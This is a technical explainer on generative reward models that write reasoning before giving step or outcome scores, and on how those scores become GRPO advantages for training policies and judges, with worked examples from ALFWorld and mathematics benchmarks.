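# Generative reward models that reason before scoring, and how their step judgments become training advantages

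## Reward models, reinforcement learning and advantages

A generative reward model is a language model that reads another model's work, reasons about it in writing and then gives a score. Developers use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and each training update makes its better attempts more likely. A score can cover a whole attempt or one step of it. Step scores matter most on long tasks, such as operating a computer or doing a chore in a simulated house, because a single success-or-failure signal at the end doesn't show which actions helped.

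The policy is the language model being trained. A trajectory is one complete attempt at a task, and it consists of steps. A step is one action by an agent or one segment of a written solution to a mathematics problem.

For example, an agent might have to put a washed cup on a shelf. At each turn it reads a short description of the room and replies with a command. A good trajectory might be to go to the table, take the cup, go to the sink, wash the cup, go to the shelf, and put the cup on the shelf. Real benchmarks have similar tasks. *ALFWorld* (2020), a set of household text games, has a "Clean & Place" category with 650 training tasks, and *Multi²* (2026) gives "place a clean mug on a desk" as a typical instruction. The game counts an attempt as a success only if the agent completes the full instruction.

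That success signal is an outcome reward, a reward for the final result. It usually comes from an automatic check, which here gives 1 if the washed cup ends up on the shelf and 0 if not. A process reward scores a single step, such as +1 for washing the cup or −1 for carrying it to the shelf dirty. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines both over tokens, the small units in which language models write. With outcome rewards, every token gets zero except the last, which gets the score of the whole response. With step rewards, the last token of each step gets that step's score. A simulator can check where the cup ended up, but it has no rule for judging whether the third of forty commands was sensible, so developers use reward models for that.

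### Scalar and generative reward models

The older design is the scalar reward model, which returns one number and writes nothing. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of the field, describes the usual build: a Transformer, the standard network behind language models, with a "value head" that outputs the number. Its training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the preferred one, and training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss

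$$L = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $r_c$ is the score of the chosen response and $r_r$ the score of the rejected one. The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between them into a probability that the chosen response wins. With scores of 2 and 1 that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31; with the scores the wrong way round it is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31.

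The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. A score of 2 therefore has meaning only in comparison with other scores for the same prompt. The approach also assumes that preferences fit on a single scale. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* traces the method to Bradley and Terry's 1952 statistical model and notes that real preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing and are sometimes circular.

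A generative reward model, or judge, keeps the ability to write. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) compares one with a scalar model, trained to classify solutions as right or wrong, on a school arithmetic problem. Hulu and Disney Plus cost 10 dollars a month each, with 20% off for taking both, and a solution had overlooked the word "each" and priced the pair at 8 dollars. The scalar model gave this solution a score of 0.999 out of 1. The judge worked through the solution step by step and got 16 dollars for the bundle. The probability it gave that the answer was correct, averaged over several written checks, was 0.0015. The example was hand-picked, so it illustrates the mechanism but is little evidence of how often the mechanism helps. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) applies the term "generative reward model" both to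 "Thinking" models, which reason before the verdict, and to "Answer-Only" models, which output the verdict alone. Here, "judge" means the thinking kind.

The first judges were off-the-shelf models given prompts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that strong ones agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. Prompted judges were worse at checking reasoning, and in 2024 Zhang and colleagues trained judges to do this on written checks that ended in Yes or No. When such a judge picked the best of several candidate solutions, the share of problems solved on the grade-school test GSM8K rose from 73% to 93.4%. Researchers began training judges with reinforcement learning in 2025. *J1* (2025) used it to optimise both the reasoning and the verdict, while *RM-R1* (2025) found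 it insufficient alone and first trained the judge to imitate existing reasoning. *RL Tango* (2025) alternated between training the judge and training the policy. In *RLAnything*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) extended joint training to agents in ALFWorld and on computer desktops, using the same step judgments to train both models. A comparison in *V1* (2026) supports the general idea of joint training, since a model that learned to check its own current solutions did better on every benchmark than one that learned on solutions prepared in advance. The latest variant, *VeriFine* (2026), updates the policy, the judge and the choice of training data in rounds.

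### The policy gradient and its baseline

However a reward comes about, training has to convert it into a change in the policy's parameters. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models after their initial training, boils the conversion down to one expression:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. The weight $\Psi$ measures how good the action was. The update makes the action more likely if $\Psi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

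The obvious choice for $\Psi$ is the reward itself, which works on average but makes single updates very noisy. Suppose the agent picks between two commands with equal probability, earning a reward of 10 for the first and 9 for the second, and a single parameter, the log-odds of the first command, controls the choice. The gradient is +0.5 when the agent picks the first command and −0.5 when it picks the second, so the updates are +5 and −4.5. Their average, +0.25, correctly favours the first command, but each update is around twenty times that size, and half of them favour the second.

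Subtracting 9.5 from both rewards changes the updates to 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.25 and (−0.5) × (−0.5) = +0.25. Their average is the same as before, but they no longer vary.

The 9.5 is a baseline. It does not change the average update because probabilities must sum to one. Making one action more likely makes others less likely, so the gradients, weighted by how often each action occurs, sum to zero, and so does any constant multiple of them. For this to hold, the baseline must not depend on the action, as Bay and Yearick (2026) state in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Whether the baseline also reduces variance depends on its value. A baseline of −100 would keep the average at +0.25, but the updates would swing between +55 and −54.5, so a useful baseline is near the expected reward.

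The result of the subtraction is the advantage, a signed weight that measures how much better or worse the action turned out than expected. When the advantage replaces $\Psi$, it determines how strongly an update makes a piece of output more or less likely.

### Advantages from a group

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used for much of the early training of chatbots on human feedback, gets its baseline from a value function, another model that learns to predict future reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) raised two objections to using this value model. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it requires extra memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because it should be accurate at every token but the reward usually arrives only at the last one.

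The paper's replacement is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy answers the same question several times, and the average reward of these answers serves as the baseline. For rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ in a group of $G$ outputs, the advantage of output $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{d},$$

where $m$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $d$ is their standard deviation.

Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation is called standardisation. Because the resulting scores are relative to the group, it also suits scalar reward models, whose scores have no fixed zero.

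If the agent attempts the cup task four times and succeeds twice, its rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0. Each reward is 0.5 away from the mean of 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. (This standard deviation divides the sum of squared differences by four, as in Bay and Yearick's definition. Software that divides by three gives advantages of ±0.87.) With one success in four, the success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58, so a rare success changes the policy more than a common one.

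The group mean includes the reward it is subtracted from, so it depends slightly on the action. Bay and Yearick show that this is harmless, because subtracting the group mean gives the same result as subtracting the mean of the other outputs, apart from a constant factor of $(G-1)/G$.

The division is more contentious, because it changes what training maximises. With right-or-wrong rewards and $k$ correct answers out of $G$, Bay and Yearick prove that the GRPO update for one question equals

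$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-),$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average gradients of the correct and the incorrect answers. The factor in front is the group's standard deviation. Without the division the factor would be the standard deviation squared, which shrinks faster as a group becomes lopsided. Dividing therefore shifts weight towards questions that the policy almost always or almost never solves. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, the share of the training signal from such extreme questions rises from 13.9% to 24.7%. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out for this reason.

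If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, each reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and so is the standard deviation. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, as *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does. The advantages are then zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group.

Groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails are common. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts is unanimous in this way with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For an agent that manages the cup task one time in twenty, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no success. Bay and Yearick put the rate of unanimous groups on Big-Math at 44% for groups of eight. DAPO samples extra groups and discards the unanimous ones, which keeps the training batches full but still uses computation on attempts that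 provide no training signal.

### The clipped objective

Developers often take several updates from one batch of samples, since generating the samples is expensive. After the first update the policy is no longer the one that produced them, and large steps on stale data can wreck it. GRPO borrows PPO's safeguard. For every token in output $i$ it computes

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}},$$

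where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. The objective, which training maximises, is the average of this quantity over the tokens of each output and then over the outputs in the group.

Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far at once. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the objective for a token with a positive advantage stops growing once the token has become 20% more likely, and the gradient there drops to zero. For a token with a negative advantage, the same happens once it has become 20% less likely. Because of the minimum, clipping applies only in the direction the advantage favours, so if a token with a positive advantage has become much less likely, the gradient still raises its probability. The last term, with weight $\beta$, penalises drift from a frozen reference copy of the policy.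 In DeepSeekMath's runs, the policy took a single update per batch, so the ratio was 1 and clipping had no effect.

### One reward for every step

The advantage $A_i$ in this objective has no token index. When the reward covers only the outcome, GRPO gives the same advantage to every token of an output, and therefore to every step of a trajectory.

Suppose that in one of the two successful attempts at the cup task, the agent opened the fridge and wandered into the bedroom before washing the cup. Each of those commands gets +1, the same as the washing. If the agent washed the cup properly in one of the failed attempts but then left it on the table, that washing step gets −1.

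Over enough trajectories, these errors average out. Washing occurs in every success but only some failures, so its average credit is positive. But in any single trajectory, the credit for one step also reflects luck and mistakes in all the others, and this noise grows with the trajectory's length. Pan and colleagues attribute this difficulty, known as the credit assignment problem, to sparse outcome rewards. Wang and colleagues, whose agents take up to 40 steps per training attempt in ALFWorld, assume that a binary outcome provides too little supervision at such lengths.

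DeepSeekMath provided early evidence that finer-grained rewards help. In its GRPO experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, rewarding each reasoning step gave better results on two mathematics benchmarks than rewarding only the outcome.

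## How a judge writes its reasoning and arrives at a score

A training system rewards a single step by filling in a prompt template, sending it to the judge and taking a number from the reply. The template determines what evidence the judge has and what counts as a good step, so two judges built on the same language model can give the same step opposite scores if their templates differ.

### What the judge sees

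In RLAnything's desktop experiments, Wang and colleagues give the judge the task, a text list of the agent's earlier actions, the two latest screenshots with the action between them, and the agent's latest response, including its reasoning. The judge can compare the screen before and after that action, but it can't see earlier screens. If the agent misread a figure five steps ago, the judge could detect the error only from the text list of actions. The policy gets three screenshots instead of two.

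The ALFWorld judge works from text. Its prompt starts with everything the agent read at that step, which is the history so far and a numbered list of possible commands. It then gives the agent's reasoning, the command it chose, and the game's next observation.

Neither template includes the trajectory's final result, so the judge's score can't simply copy the outcome reward. For example, when the judge assesses the washing of a cup, its prompt doesn't show whether the cup later reached the shelf.

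### From the instructions to a number

The ALFWorld judge must give 1 if three conditions all hold and −1 otherwise:

- The action suits the current observation and the task. Reasonable exploration counts.
- The agent's reasoning is present, relevant and free of contradictions, and it mentions no invented objects or places.
- The number the agent chose is on the list, and the next observation fits the action.

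The prompt's instructions end with "think first then put the final score in" `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around an answer.

Suppose the agent is at the sink with an unwashed cup and decides to go to the shelf. The following judgment is an invented illustration, not output from a real system:

> The task is to put a washed cup on the shelf. The agent is at the sink with the cup. It chooses command 4, "go to shelf", because "the cup is already clean". No earlier observation mentions washing, so the reasoning relies on something that did not happen. Leaving the sink now also brings the agent no closer to finishing the task. Command 4 is on the list, and the next observation does show the agent at the shelf, so the third condition holds. The first two fail. `\boxed{-1}`

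A program reads the −1 in the box and records it as the vote. The policy's reward uses only this number, but RLAnything also uses the reasoning to rewrite tasks that are much too hard or too easy for the policy. A language model summarises the judge's criticisms, and the system uses the summary in the rewrite.

Because all three conditions must hold, a step can fail on its reasoning alone. An agent that washes the cup at the right moment but writes no reasoning gets −1. Early in training, the ALFWorld policy often acted without adequate reasoning, and its written reasoning then quickly grew longer. The second condition directly rewards this change, so it may have contributed to it.

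### The next state as evidence

Tasks in a simulated house have a rule for success, but a personal assistant's tasks, such as answering emails or editing files, usually don't. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains such assistants while people use them, with a judge that relies on what happens after each output. This next state can be the user's reply or the result of a tool the assistant called. For agents in other settings, it can be a terminal's error message, a changed screen or the results of software tests.

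The judge receives the assistant's output and the next state, with a label for whether the next state came from a user or a tool. It first classifies the next state as progress, a correction or unclear, and then gives a vote:

- **+1** if the user moves on or says thanks, or if a tool returns a result without an error.
- **−1** if the user asks for another attempt or a change, or repeats the request in other words, or if the action causes an error.
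- **0** if the reaction is ambiguous, such as an unrelated follow-up question.

If an assistant lists this week's meetings and the user replies "no, I meant next week", the vote should be −1. If the user asks about the weather instead, the vote should be 0, and the turn provides no reward for training. Under a separate prompt, the judge also decides whether the next state contains a useful correction. If it does, the judge writes a hint of one to three sentences, and the policy can learn from this hint even when the vote was 0.

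Reactions are plentiful but are indirect evidence of quality. A user who misses a mistake may thank the assistant for a wrong answer. When a user changes their mind, the judge gives −1 to work that was fine, because its prompt counts change requests as negative feedback. A tool call that opens the wrong file returns no error, so the rule for tools favours +1. In the paper's tests of personal assistants, language models played students, teaching assistants and teachers. Their scripts specified what to complain about, so their reactions were probably more consistent than those of real users.

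RLAnything also gives its judges the next state, but the ALFWorld prompt uses it mainly to check that the action did what the agent described. The verdict depends on the task and the agent's reasoning as well.

### Score formats

With a binary score, a judge must rate every step as good or bad, including harmless steps that achieve little. Adding 0 gives the judge a third option, but designers use it differently. *PRISM* (2026) scores candidate solutions to mathematics and science problems at inference time, not during training, so that a model can revise them and choose among them. Its judge gives 0 to correct but trivial steps and −1 to anything ambiguous or impossible to verify, whereas OpenClaw-RL gives 0 to ambiguous cases.

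The two rules suit different purposes. Counting doubt against a solution is reasonable when someone is choosing which one to trust, but in training, an unclear reaction gives no reason to push the policy either way.

Longer scales are common for judging whole responses. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) uses a 0 to 10 scale to train a model that reasons in invented symbols instead of sentences. The judge's prompt lists helpfulness, accuracy, clarity, relevance and safety as criteria and describes every point on the scale. A 5, for example, is an adequate response with clear gaps. The judge returns a small data record with the score first, then two to four sentences of explanation.

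The order matters because language models write from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the score can't influence it. Ramji and colleagues' judge, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, avoids this problem by running in a mode that produces reasoning before the record. A model without such a mode would write the score first and then justify it.

A pairwise judge names the better of two responses. According to *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the classic way to get a reward from such preference labels is to take the probability that the model gives to the label. Pairwise judging needs no fixed scale, but comparing every pair among eight responses takes 28 judgments. Pairwise judging also fits agents' steps poorly, because after a few actions the agent may be at the sink in one trajectory and in the bedroom in another, and the judge would be comparing moves made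 in different situations.

The meaning of a zero shows how little a number conveys without its prompt:

| Source | What gets a score | Possible scores | Meaning of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, RLAnything | One step | +1, −1 | Not available |
| Wang and colleagues, OpenClaw-RL | One turn of a personal assistant | +1, 0, −1 | Unclear reaction |
| *PRISM* | Each step of a solution | +1, 0, −1 | Correct but trivial |
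| Ramji and colleagues | A whole response | 0 to 10 | Complete failure |
| Zhang and colleagues | A whole solution | 0 to 1 | No probability on "Yes" |

### The written verdict and its probability

The method in the last row of the table reads the score differently. A system can use the number or word that the judge wrote, or the probability that the judge assigned to it. Pan and colleagues divide generative reward models into critique-based and probability-based ones in roughly this way.

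The 2024 judge of Zhang and colleagues, called GenRM, combines written criticism with a probability. It receives a problem $x$, a proposed solution $y$ and the instruction "Let's verify step by step", and it writes a rationale $v$. Then comes the question $I$, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability of "Yes" as the next token:

$$r(x, y) = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v, I).$$

A simpler version omits the rationale and takes the probability directly after the question. In both versions, solutions with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 would get the same written verdict but different scores. The difference in scores matters when choosing the best of several candidates and in GRPO, where the policy learns nothing from a group with identical rewards.

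The probability of "Yes" depends on the rationale that precedes it. One of the paper's examples is a solution that gives the intercept of a line as −23/2 instead of −13. GenRM, which had been trained only on grade-school problems, wrote a rationale that found the algebra mistake and ended in "No". Yet its average score over several rationales was 0.438, so other rationales must have given "Yes" a high probability. A scalar model trained on the same data scored this wrong solution 0.827. GenRM's average is better, but it also shows that a single judgment of this solution would have been unreliable.

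The model may also put some probability on tokens other than "Yes" and "No". *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles this with the margin

$$\Delta = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$$

and uses $\sigma(\Delta)$ as the score, with the same function $\sigma$ as in the Bradley-Terry loss. This works out as the share of "Yes" among the two options. If "Yes" has probability 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the margin is 1.10 and the score is 0.75. The paper applies the method to one criterion at a time, without a written rationale. It also tests a probe, a small classifier that reads the verdict from the model's internal activations while the model itself stays unchanged.

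Numerical scores need more care because a number can span several tokens. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) gives the example of a true score of 3.8. The probability of the first token, "3", is not very informative, since ".8" may follow. Restricting the judge to whole numbers from 1 to 5 solves this but rounds 3.8 up to 4. The paper keeps the whole numbers but averages them, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it. With probability 0.2 on 3 and 0.8 on 4, the average is 3.8. A second solution with 0.9 on 4 and 0.1 on 5 gets 4.1, although the written score is 4 for both.

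To read these probabilities, a program must first find the token that holds the score. Written reasoning also contains other digits, such as those in "Step 2" or "5 charts". *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a study of judges that also read images, describes a search in three stages. The program looks for the label "Score:" and takes the next digit from 1 to 5. Without that label, it looks for a digit shortly after the word "score" or "rating", and if that fails, it takes the last suitable digit in the text. The first stage found the score in at least 95% of the outputs of two judges, and a manual check of 300 outputs found no errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, so the researchers assigned a probability of 0.00001 to any score missing from that list.

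Some developers use such probabilities directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) does this with judges that compare answers with a reference answer, on the grounds that confidence gives a steadier signal when the data are noisy or ambiguous. RLAnything and OpenClaw-RL instead use the number the judge writes, and can sample several votes for a more reliable result.

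### One call or many

GenRM gives one score to a complete solution. Process rewards need a score for every step, and the judge can produce these in a single reply or in separate ones. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains generative reward models in three single-reply formats. The first contains only a verdict on the final answer, the second adds a verdict for each step, and the third also includes a rationale before each step's verdict. The judges GenPRM and StepWiser also reason about individual steps.

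*PRISM* also covers all steps in one reply. The judge writes one line per step, with a note of at most twelve words and a score, and then a verdict on the final answer. A program ignores the notes and computes the share of good steps,

$$q = \frac{n_+ + 0.5\,n_0}{n_+ + n_0 + n_-},$$

where $n_+$, $n_0$ and $n_-$ count the steps with each score. If the judge considers the final answer correct, the solution gets $0.5 + 0.5q$. If the judge considers it wrong, the solution gets $0.3q$. With seven steps at +1, two at 0 and one at −1, $q$ is 0.8, so the solution scores 0.9 with an answer judged correct and 0.24 with one judged wrong. Good steps can improve a solution's rank but can't rescue a wrong answer.

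The prompt also requires the judge to give −1 to every later step that depends on a mistake. This makes sense for a derivation, where a wrong line undermines whatever builds on it. It would be a poor rule for the cup task, because if an agent walks into the wrong room, walking out is a good step.

RLAnything uses a separate call for each judgment. The judge sees no later steps, so hindsight can't affect its score, and it can write as much about one step as it needs. But this takes many calls. In the desktop experiments, each training round had 12 tasks with 8 trajectories of up to 30 steps, and three judgments per step, for a maximum of 8,640 calls. Judging a whole trajectory in each call, and doing so three times per trajectory, would take 288. For ALFWorld, with 16 tasks and up to 40 steps, the maximum is 15,360.

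Both approaches require marking where each step begins and ends. An agent's actions provide natural boundaries, but a written solution may not. *PRISM* uses a solution's own step markers if it has them and otherwise splits the text at blank lines. The paper acknowledges that the scores are less informative when these breaks don't match the logic of the argument.

### When the output can't be parsed

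A judge may omit the box, write "1 or −1" inside it, or start solving the task instead of judging it. In OpenClaw-RL, Wang and colleagues guard against the last of these by including the instruction "Do NOT continue the trajectory." in a prompt for judging mathematics agents. No prompt prevents every failure, so the system needs a rule for handling replies without a usable score.

OpenClaw-RL treats an invalid score as a 0, so the turn provides no evaluative reward. This loses some data but doesn't penalise the policy for the judge's formatting errors. *PRISM*'s rule is much harsher. If a single line of the judge's output is missing or malformed, the whole solution gets a score of 0, raised slightly to avoid division by zero. A solution with a wrong answer can get up to 0.3, so a correct solution can rank below a wrong one because the judge misplaced a tag. Used in training, this rule would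 penalise the policy for the judge's error.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* counts unreadable verdicts as invalid predictions. Its probability method avoids this problem because "Yes" and "No" always have some probability at the chosen position.

In RLAnything, Wang and colleagues state that the judge's final score can only be 1 or −1, but their prompt for summarising errors also lists 0 as a possible value for the extracted score. They don't explain the 0, which may stand for replies without a readable score.

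### Correctness and progress

A step judge can assess whether a step is correct or whether it helps to reach the goal, and the two assessments often differ. For example, if an agent looking for a cup opens an empty fridge for the second time, the command is valid and the agent may describe it accurately, but the step achieves nothing. Looking in the wrong cupboard for the first time doesn't find the cup either, but it rules out a place and may be a sensible move.

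The systems above combine the two criteria in different ways. RLAnything defines −1 as an error or a lack of progress, so the second visit to the fridge should get −1. Its ALFWorld prompt accepts reasonable exploration, so the first look in the cupboard can get 1. *PRISM* would give 0 to a correct line of mathematics that doesn't advance the solution. OpenClaw-RL's prompt for mathematics agents requires a step to be "helpful and correct" and has no middle score.

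Progress is harder to judge because it depends on what happens later, so the judge is partly forecasting. The next observation shows that the agent picked up the cup, but not whether the agent will remember to wash it.

Wang and colleagues measured the two abilities separately. To measure what they call process accuracy, they compared the judge's scores with labels from a stronger model. That model judged each step eight times, and the majority judgment became the label. The labelling prompt for ALFWorld resembles the training prompt but leaves out the requirement that the action suit the task's goal. To measure outcome accuracy, they tested how well the step scores predicted the trajectory's final result.

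| Judge before any joint training | Process accuracy | Outcome accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop tasks (Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking) | 86.0% | 55.2% |
| ALFWorld (Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct) | 47.0% | 59.6% |

The desktop judge agreed with the stronger model on most steps but predicted success poorly. The ALFWorld judge agreed with the stronger model on fewer than half the steps but predicted success slightly better, so being good at matching the stronger model evidently doesn't make a judge good at predicting success, or vice versa.

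The process labels come from a model and may be wrong, so these figures measure agreement with the labels, not whether the judge is correct. Labels from other models gave similar results, with 83.4% for the desktop judge and 40.5% for the ALFWorld judge. Some of the disagreement in ALFWorld may come from differences between the prompts. If the judge used the training prompt in this test, it could give −1 to a valid but pointless step that the labelling prompt would accept, and the comparison would count this as the judge's mistake.

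## How judges are trained before they are used

A judge that is only prompted can be as weak as RLAnything's ALFWorld judge was at the start, so many developers train a judge before using it to score a policy's steps. Most published work on training step judges is in mathematics, where a program can compare a solution's final answer with the known one. The training data are solutions with a label on each step, usually just "correct" or "incorrect".

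### Where step labels come from

People can supply the labels, as in PRM800K, a public dataset with about 712,000 human labels for steps in model-written solutions to competition problems. Labelling on this scale is expensive, so many developers automate it by giving a language model the problem and the first few steps of a solution, then having it finish the solution many times. The share of continuations that reach the right answer estimates how promising the solution is after the last of those steps.

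Suppose a model writes 64 continuations from each point in a solution:

| Point in the solution | Correct endings | Success rate | Rate after the step ÷ rate before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | 32 of 64 | 0.50 | – |
| After step 1 | 32 of 64 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| After step 2 | 28 of 64 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| After step 3 | 7 of 64 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The simplest rule labels a step correct if any continuation from it succeeds. All three steps pass. Even step 3, where something clearly went wrong, passes because the model writing the continuations sometimes recovers from the error. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead labels a step correct if the ratio in the last column, called relative progress, is at least 0.8, so step 2 passes and step 3 fails.

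A threshold of 1 would often fail steps that do no harm, because the estimates are noisy. If a step leaves the true success rate at one half, the ratio of two estimates from 64 continuations each will fall below 1 nearly half the time, and below 0.8 about one time in ten. With 16 continuations each, the ratio falls below 0.8 about a quarter of the time. Zhao and colleagues use 32 to 128 continuations per step, with the most for the hardest problems.

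More continuations reduce the noise, but the label still depends on the model that writes them, because a strong model may recover from a bad step and a weak one may fail after a good step. The method also needs a known final answer. *ScalePRM* does not need one because it pools many judgments of the same solution.

### What ProcessBench measures

Most of these judges have been tested on *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which contains 3,400 solutions written by twelve language models to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. For each solution, the judge must identify the first wrong step or declare every step correct. The test ignores steps after the first error because their correctness is debatable when, for example, they apply valid algebra to a wrong number.

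To create the answer key, three experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics labelled each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more experts joined until three gave the same answer. The researchers dropped the roughly 30% of solutions on which the experts never reached that agreement, so the benchmark leaves out many of the cases that experts find hardest to judge.

The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. A judge that accepts 96% of the correct solutions but locates only 19% of the errors scores about 32, far below the ordinary average of 57.5.

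Zheng and colleagues also found that solutions with correct final answers often contain a flawed step. The share was 3.5% for grade-school problems but 51.8% for Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem sets. This is a serious problem for labels from continuations, which count any route to the right answer as a success. Zhao and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter scalar model scored 28.9 after training on such labels and 56.5 after training on PRM800K's human labels. The two datasets also contain different solutions, so label quality may not explain the whole gap. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still found step annotations particularly important for ProcessBench, and a model trained on automatically produced pseudo-labels scored very low.

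OpenAI's o1-mini, prompted but not trained as a judge, scored 87.9 on the original 2024 test, higher than any trained judge described below. Small trained judges are attractive because they cost less to run, which matters when a single round of policy training can need thousands of judgments.

### Learning from written critiques

A step label contains no reasoning, so a judge can't learn to write a critique from labels alone. The usual solution is to ask a capable model for critiques, discard those whose verdicts contradict the labels, and train the judge to reproduce the rest.

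Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained their judge, ThinkPRM, on only 1,000 critiques, which covered about 8,000 step labels. The reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview wrote the critiques while reviewing solutions from PRM800K. The researchers kept a critique only if its verdict on every step matched the human label, it was in the right format, and it was no longer than 4,096 tokens. Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter judge on these critiques took an hour and a half on one graphics processor.

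In one sample critique, the judge checks a solution about a 4 by 2 by 2 block with a unit cube cut from a corner. It recomputes the original surface area as 40, then expresses doubt about the claim that the cut leaves the area unchanged. It works out that the cut removes three outer faces and exposes three new ones, and marks the step correct.

On the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, Khalifa and colleagues found that the 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM scored up to 8 points higher than a model that labels steps without reasoning, even though that model had trained on all 712,000 labels. A 1.5-billion-parameter judge improved by more than 70 points after training. Some of this gain probably comes from learning to complete a judgment, since untrained models often tried to solve the problem themselves or repeated text until they ran out of tokens. Changing a few words of the prompt could also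 move the untrained models' scores by 3 to 4 points.

The step labels served only as a filter, but they mattered. When Khalifa and colleagues ignored them and checked only whether the last verdict matched the correctness of the final answer, they collected 128,000 critiques instead of 65,000, but the resulting judge was clearly worse at guiding a search for solutions. One weakness of judging all steps in one reply is that once ThinkPRM marks a step incorrect, it is more likely to mark later ones incorrect too.

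In GenPRM, the judge analyses a step in words, writes a short program to check it, and gets the program's output before giving its verdict. If a solution states that 17 × 23 = 381, the judge can run the multiplication and get 391. To make the training data, Zhao and colleagues had QwQ-32B write such analyses, and it usually reconsidered when the program's output conflicted with its analysis. They threw out a solution if the model's verdict on any step disagreed with the relative-progress label. This removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 examples.

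The 7-billion-parameter GenPRM scored 75.2 on ProcessBench with one judgment per step, while a version trained on the same data to answer only Yes or No scored 60.0. Most of the improvement came from reasoning in words. With eight judgments per step, judges trained on words alone scored 78.8, those trained on code alone scored 69.6, and those trained on both scored 80.5. The labelling rule mattered less. With one judgment per step, the score was 73.2 when a step was labelled correct if any continuation succeeded, and 72.3 when the rule required a ratio of at least 1, which fits the argument about noise.

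A judge can also learn from its failures. She, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *R-PRM*, first trained a judge on 289,000 critiques that agreed with PRM800K's labels, and it scored 65.2. They then paired critiques that reached the right verdict with critiques of the same step that reached the wrong one. Training on 269,000 such examples with Direct Preference Optimization, a method that makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected text, raised the score to 70.4. (Both scores average ten judgments per step.)

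The higher score came with a trade-off. On Omni-MATH, the second stage raised the share of errors the judge located from 40.1% to 55.5% but cut the share of sound solutions it accepted from 75.5% to 65.6%. In policy training, such a judge would catch more mistakes but also penalise more good steps.

### StepWiser and reinforcement learning of the judge

Reinforcement learning trains a judge on its own critiques. The judge writes several judgments of the same step and gets a reward for each verdict that matches the label. The rewards become advantages as they do for a policy. If three of four judgments are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. Training then makes the whole text of the correct judgments more likely, including the reasoning.

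In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a full pipeline around this idea, starting with how to define a step. Splitting a solution at blank lines often separates a sentence from the equation it introduces, which leaves the judge with fragments. So they had a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, divide correct solutions into chunks that each serve one purpose, such as setting up an equation or checking an answer. They kept only divisions that left the text unchanged and trained the policy on them, so that it marks its own chunks as it writes. The 7-billion-parameter policy went from 9.9 steps per solution to 6.8, and its accuracy on the mathematics test MATH500 stayed at 73.3%.

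For the labels, the policy wrote 16 continuations from each chunk. Xiong and colleagues tried three rules:

- **Absolute:** a chunk is good if any continuation succeeds.
- **Ratio:** a chunk is good if the success rate after it, divided by the rate before it, exceeds a threshold such as 0.8.
- **Effective reward:** a chunk is good if its success rate $Q$, plus a weighted change in the chance that the best of $n$ attempts succeeds, is positive.

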